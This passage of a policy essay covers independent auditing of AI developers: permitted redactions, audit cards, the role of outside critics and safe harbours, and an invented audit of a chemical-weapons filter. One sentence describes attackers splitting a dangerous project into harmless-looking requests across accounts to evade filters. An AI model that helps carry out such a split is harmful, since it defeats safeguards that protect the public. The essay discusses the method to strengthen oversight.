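A company that can edit a report can undo most of the other safeguards. The contract should list the permitted reasons for a redaction and let the evaluator say what kind of material is missing and whether removing it affected the conclusions. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in reply to a reader. The redacted material included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist OpenAI had completed, and Sato said none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. Such a list takes little effort to write and belongs in the report itself, where all readers can see it.

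A company can still stretch the listed reasons for redaction. The House bill allows redactions to protect trade secrets, security, privacy and a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Almost any serious safety fault involves a risk-prevention mechanism, so a company could try to redact the fault for that reason. The bill partly guards against this by requiring the public version to describe and justify each redaction. If the attorney general or a participating state's attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the supervising official must review it within 30 days and may read the original in private.

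The bill also sends the verifier's report to the government and the company at the same time. The company can then repair a fault quickly, but it can't hide the fault from the government by repairing it first. Public readers need similar protection, so a rule should require the report to list every serious fault that existed when the audit began, with the dates it was found and repaired. Companies might respond by calling serious faults minor, so the evaluator should decide how serious each fault is.

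Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors and add evidence at set points. The company's comments would stay on record, so readers could see what it asked to change. If the auditor and the company still disagreed, an arbitrator could settle the dispute while the rest of the audit continued. This process is fairer to the company than publishing without notice.

### Audit cards

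Readers can judge these arrangements only if the report mentions them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for reporting this context. An audit card covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It also gives the reasons for their choices, their assumptions, and the limits of the evidence. For the chemical weapon claim, a card might state that the company chose the evaluator, that the evaluator had eight days with the model, and that the result would no longer apply if the company gave the model new tools.

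Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how much they disclosed, using a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the auditors evaluated, but only 0.35 on the auditors' access and 0.15 on how the auditors were selected and paid. Seventeen gave no information on selection and pay. Developers wrote many of these reports themselves and may have thought the question didn't apply. The AEF-1 checklist, which came later, lists some of the same information for evaluators to provide.

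A card takes little time to fill in, but it measures openness, not quality. A report could get full marks for review just by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and why. An evaluator could also fill in every box honestly and still be biased by a friendship, so cards are most useful for letting readers see and criticize the other safeguards or their absence.

### Critics with no agreement

Critics who have no agreement with a company have no private access to lose. They can also object to the question an audit is meant to answer. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Outside critics could argue that the law set the wrong question, even though auditors working under it had to answer that question.

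Outsiders can run some tests better than invited evaluators. For example, an attacker might split a dangerous project into harmless-looking requests and send them from several accounts. Brundage and colleagues point out that special treatment would spoil a test of whether the company would notice, so the tester has to look like an ordinary customer.

This kind of testing can break a company's terms of service. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell’AI* summarises a 2024 open letter, which warned that companies could close researchers' accounts or sue them. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop later that year, where Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that legal protections for security testing needed to explicitly cover other AI problems, such as discrimination and harmful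 outputs.

One partial safeguard is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith. The security company HackerOne launched one for AI in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026). Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action, to waive some restrictive terms of service and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim. But adoption is voluntary, and the promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. A safe harbour written into law would protect critics of companies that refuse to make the promise. It would need conditions, such as reporting a dangerous weakness privately first, or criminals could claim to be researchers.

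Critics can't see internal models, unpublished trials or the logs that would show how often a fault caused harm. They can also be biased, for example if a rival company funds them or if they have built their reputation on attacking the industry, so they should disclose their ties as auditors do. Critics are most useful for checking which questions auditors ask, but they can't replace someone who has seen the records.

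### An invented audit

Suppose an evaluator working inside an AI company is testing the filter that blocks questions about chemical weapons. On 4 May she finds that a faulty update switched the filter off for some business customers on 2 March. The company's own monitoring had missed this for nine weeks. Engineers restore the filter on 7 May, and the company asks her to remove the passage about the fault from her report. It argues that the fault no longer exists, that the details could help attackers and that rivals would use the story to win customers.

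The auditor would probably find these arguments persuasive if the company paid her, controlled her access and had the right to approve her report. The filter works now, and she likes the engineers who fixed it.

With the safeguards in place, a fund pays the auditor, and an outside body will assign next year's evaluator. Her access is guaranteed until December. In her sealed plan, she promised to test the filter for every type of customer and to report all serious failures, including repaired ones, so leaving this one out would visibly break that promise. The regulator received her draft when the company did.

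The auditor's contract allows redactions to protect security and customers' privacy, but not to avoid embarrassment. She removes the customers' names and the technical description of the update. She keeps the dates and the finding that the company's monitoring failed, and prints the company's objection beside them. To check the repair, a colleague who gave no advice on it tests the filter again, and a second organisation repeats a random fifth of the tests. The published passage reads: "The filter was off for some business customers from 2 March to 7 May. The company's monitoring did not detect this. We have confirmed the repair."

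If the company still insists that the dates are a security risk, an independent reviewer reads the full text and decides within 30 days. Until then, the report appears with a marked gap and the company's stated reason for it.

These safeguards would have been useless if the agreed scope had covered only the public chatbot, because the auditor would never have tested the business accounts. Her report could have been accurate without mentioning the fault. The audit card would at least have shown that nobody had checked those accounts. A critic with a business account might then have tested it and found the filter off, but could not have learned how long it had been off or that the company's monitoring had missed it.
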